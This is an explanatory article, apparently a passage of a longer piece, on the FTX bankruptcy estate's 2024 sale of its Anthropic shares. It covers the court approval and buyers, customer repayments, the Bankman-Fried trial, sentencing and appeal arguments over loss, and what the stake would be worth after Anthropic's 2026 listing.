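On 2 February 2024 the estate, which had no buyer yet, asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell the shares in several batches without a full hearing for each one. For each batch it would file a notice, and creditors would have a short time to object. According to Blockworks, the estate hoped to sell at "optimal" times following Anthropic's fundraising, presumably because investors who had missed out on new shares might want existing ones.

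Press reports in March 2024 said that Anthropic's executives could object to a proposed buyer but took no part in the negotiations. The power to object is consistent with Anthropic's refusal to accept Saudi investors.

Judge John Dorsey approved the procedure on 22 February. David Adler, a lawyer who said he represented some FTX creditors, had objected that the sale might harm their rights. The estate addressed the objection by adding language about those rights to the order. According to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*, the estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told the court that the estate was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank."

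A month later, on 22 March, the estate gave notice of its first deal. It would sell about 29.47 million shares, two-thirds of the stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists the main buyers from the court filing:

- ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, agreed to pay nearly $500 million for more than 16 million shares.
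- Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, agreed to pay nearly $100 million.
- Funds managed by Fidelity agreed to pay just over $44 million for almost 1.5 million shares.

Creditors had until 1 April to object. By early June the estate had arranged to sell the other 15.07 million shares for about $452 million. The two sales raised a total of $1.336 billion.

Jane Street bought less than 8% of the stake, according to the court filing, although Fortune reported in a November 2026 article on the sale that it spent the whole $1.34 billion. At Anthropic's listing price, Jane Street's shares were worth about $2.8 billion if it kept them all, far below the $35 billion in Fortune's headline, while ATIC's were worth nearly $14 billion.

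In the same article, Grigera Naón describes the buyers as paying "firesale prices." But dividing the proceeds by the number of shares gives $30 in both the March and June sales, the same price as in the Menlo round. The estate therefore got no premium, but it also avoided the discount that bankrupt sellers often have to accept.

### What customers got back

When Dorsey confirmed the repayment plan in October 2024, the estate expected to have between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion to distribute. The Anthropic shares supplied 8% or 9% of that, and much of the rest came from selling cryptocurrencies and other investments. The estate expected 98% of its creditors, those with claims of up to $50,000, to receive about 119% of what FTX had owed them on the petition date. The extra 19% was mainly interest.

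Many customers still felt short-changed, because the court had converted their claims into dollars at that day's prices, during a crypto market panic that FTX had helped cause. The court valued one bitcoin at about $16,900, so a customer who had left one bitcoin on the exchange would get about $20,000, including interest. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, a bitcoin cost $58,787, according to the price ticker on Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), so the repayment would buy about a third of one.

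US bankruptcy law fixes the value of claims as of a single day so that creditors with different kinds of property can share one pool. The rule would have protected customers if crypto prices had kept falling, but prices rose, and customers could not benefit while the estate held their money. The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Hallucinations of Grandeur* describes customers who fell behind on car and house payments while they waited, and later interest does little to repair that kind of harm.

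### Did the profit cancel the loss?

Bankman-Fried's trial began in October 2023, while Anthropic was negotiating with new investors at a much higher valuation. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear about that valuation. In a 2023 letter in *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, prosecutors asked the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, to exclude any evidence of the shares' current value.

Prosecutors argued that the evidence could only suggest that customers would get their money back, which had no bearing on guilt. Repaying customers later would not undo the fraud, even if Bankman-Fried had sincerely expected the investments to pay for everything. Kaplan had already ruled that June that an intention to repay was legally immaterial.

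The prosecutors also warned that a debate about Anthropic's value would become a trial within the trial, because venture capital valuations depend on "highly speculative" revenue forecasts. They cited FTX, which investors had valued at about $32 billion in 2022 and whose shares were by then worthless.

The defence also had an argument for the evidence that did not depend on customers being repaid. Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment* reports that prosecutors had portrayed Alameda's venture investments as reckless, partly through testimony about expected value from Caroline Ellison, its former chief executive. Expected value is the average of a bet's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Bankman-Fried's lawyers said that Anthropic's rise gave the jury context for that testimony. But one success is weak evidence that a whole portfolio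 was prudent, and even a careful investor needs permission to use other people's money.

Kaplan did not let Bankman-Fried present evidence that he had always meant to return the money or that his investments had largely worked out, according to *The White Collar Appeal*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

The defence made a stronger version of the argument at his sentencing. On 31 January 2024, a lawyer for the estate had told the bankruptcy court that customers and creditors would eventually be paid in full. Bradley's *Crypto Comeuppance* (2024) quotes the defence as then saying that the harm to customers, lenders and investors "is zero." Prosecutors put the loss at $10 billion or more. In their sentencing memorandum, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Evidence in the SBF Trial Sets Loss Amount*, they replied that money recovered in the bankruptcy should not reduce the loss,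 because it came from events long after the fraud was discovered.

Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried on 28 March 2024, six days after the estate gave notice of the first Anthropic sale and before the deadline for objections. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes him as saying, "I reject entirely the defendant's argument that there was no actual loss." He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence because he can pay his victims from the winnings. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that he also called the repayment argument "misleading, logically flawed and speculative."

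He put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The estate's $836 million profit on the Anthropic shares supports his view. It was about a tenth of what customers had lost, so the investment could not have covered their losses by itself. Their full repayment in dollars was due much more to the recovery of the crypto market and to the estate's success in finding and selling other assets.

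On 12 June 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The judges relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that someone who uses an important lie to obtain money commits fraud even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. The appeals court wrote that whether Bankman-Fried's purchases had gone up in value was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud." Quinn Emanuel suggests that later events might still matter in other fraud cases, for instance if prosecutors accuse a defendant of lying about how risky an investment was.

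The appeals court also upheld the 25-year sentence and an order to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan had refused a new trial in April. Bankman-Fried can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, thinks the Court is unlikely to agree. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon, but the type he requested takes effect only after he has served his sentence.

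### What the stake would be worth today

Anthropic's ten-for-one share split turned the 44.54 million shares into about 445.4 million. If the estate had kept them, its stake would be worth that number multiplied by the share price, assuming each preferred share became one ordinary share at the listing. Adjusted for the split, the estate sold at $3 a share.

| Date | Share price | Value of the stake | Multiple of the 2024 proceeds |
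|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 sales | $3.00 | $1.34 billion | 1 |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0 billion | 28 |
| Close on 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | $43.3 billion | 32 |
| Morning of 4 December 2026 | $114.44 | $51.0 billion | 38 |

The last price comes from *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a market report by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Minutes earlier the shares had reached a record $124.17, which would have made the stake worth $55.3 billion. Swings of this size have been common so far. The day after the listing, the shares fell by more than 10%, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). Had the estate kept its shares, a 10% fall from the first day's close would have cost it $4.3 billion, over three times what it received for the whole stake.

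A much larger figure, $117.6 billion, circulated before the listing. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied the 7.84% that FTX held in early 2024 by $1.5 trillion, a valuation that investors were discussing when the article appeared. The article said that the calculation left out any later dilution, but that omission accounts for most of the $117.6 billion.

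Anthropic kept issuing shares after January 2024. Its fully diluted count rose from about 568 million, or 5.68 billion after the split, to about 18.1 billion at the listing, so the same 445.4 million shares fell from 7.84% of the company to about 2.5%. At the $83 offer price, the company is worth about $1.5 trillion and the stake about $37 billion. The published figure of $117.6 billion was more than three times too high. Anthropic's share price would have to reach $264 for the stake to be worth that much.

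### Should the estate have waited?

In an interview that the New York Times published on 16 November 2026, Bankman-Fried criticised the bankruptcy administrators for selling the shares. He had complained more broadly about their handling of the estate for years. At his sentencing, he claimed that the estate had billions of dollars to spare and that the people running it were squandering money. Some of his victims agree with him about the squandering. Sunil Kavuri, one of the customers who claimed to own the Anthropic shares, used most of his statement at the same hearing to accuse the estate's lawyers of selling crypto tokens and other assets too cheaply.

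The best evidence for the complaint is the timing. The estate was forecasting full repayment in January 2024, before it had sold any Anthropic shares, and it did not begin paying customers until February 2025. In a funding round the following month, investors paid about $56 a share, compared with the $30 the estate had received. If the estate had kept its stake until it started making payments, it could have raised perhaps $1.1 billion more without delaying repayment.

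The second sale looks especially costly because it brought in $452 million for shares that would have been worth $12.5 billion at the offer price. The $452 million was about 3% of what the estate expected to collect, so keeping the shares would have put little of the customers' repayment at risk.

But the estate's forecast was uncertain. It partly assumed that the Anthropic sale would go ahead, and FTX also faced about $9 billion in government claims, according to a March 2024 Blockworks headline. Kaplan, who had no reason to understate the estate's prospects, still considered full repayment speculative that month.

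The estate also had to consider who would gain from waiting. The shares rose about 28-fold between the sale and the listing, so even a 4% chance of that rise, with a total loss otherwise, would have made holding them worth more on average than selling. Bankman-Fried liked to reason this way, and an owner who keeps all the winnings might take that bet. But bankruptcy law generally limits creditors to the amount of their claims plus interest. FTX's customers could have lost part of their repayment if Anthropic had failed, while much of the gain from its success could have gone to lower-ranking claims and eventually to FTX's shareholders. Bankman-Fried had been the largest shareholder before the court ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

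This reasoning depends on the shares belonging to the estate, which Kavuri and the other objectors disputed. If they were right, customers were owed the full increase in the shares' value, not just the dollar value of their accounts in 2022, and selling early lost them a large amount of money. The repayment plan settled such claims, so the court did not have to decide who owned the shares.

Nobody buying or selling in 2024 knew that Anthropic would be worth over $1 trillion within three years. The New York Times's $15 billion valuation was below the one implied by the estate's sale price. ATIC, Jane Street and Fidelity had good reason to estimate Anthropic's prospects carefully, yet the estate found 24 buyers at $30 a share without any public sign of a bidding war. An administrator who refused that price would have been betting customers' money on forecasting Anthropic's value better than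 those investors did.

The estate would also have needed to know which of its assets to keep. In the spring of 2024 it sold a large holding of the cryptocurrency Solana at a reported $64 a token, far below the market price, because the buyers could not resell the tokens for years. That sale also infuriated creditors. When Anthropic listed, Basis Desk's ticker showed Solana at $68.50, so the estate would have gained about 7% by holding those tokens until then.

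Selling most of the Anthropic shares in March 2024 was therefore reasonable for administrators who had to repay fixed debts. The case for selling the last third in June is weaker, because the estate had cash coming in and its first payments were months away. Even so, a cautious administrator who had kept those shares would probably have sold them in 2025 for around twice the price, long before they were worth $12.5 billion.
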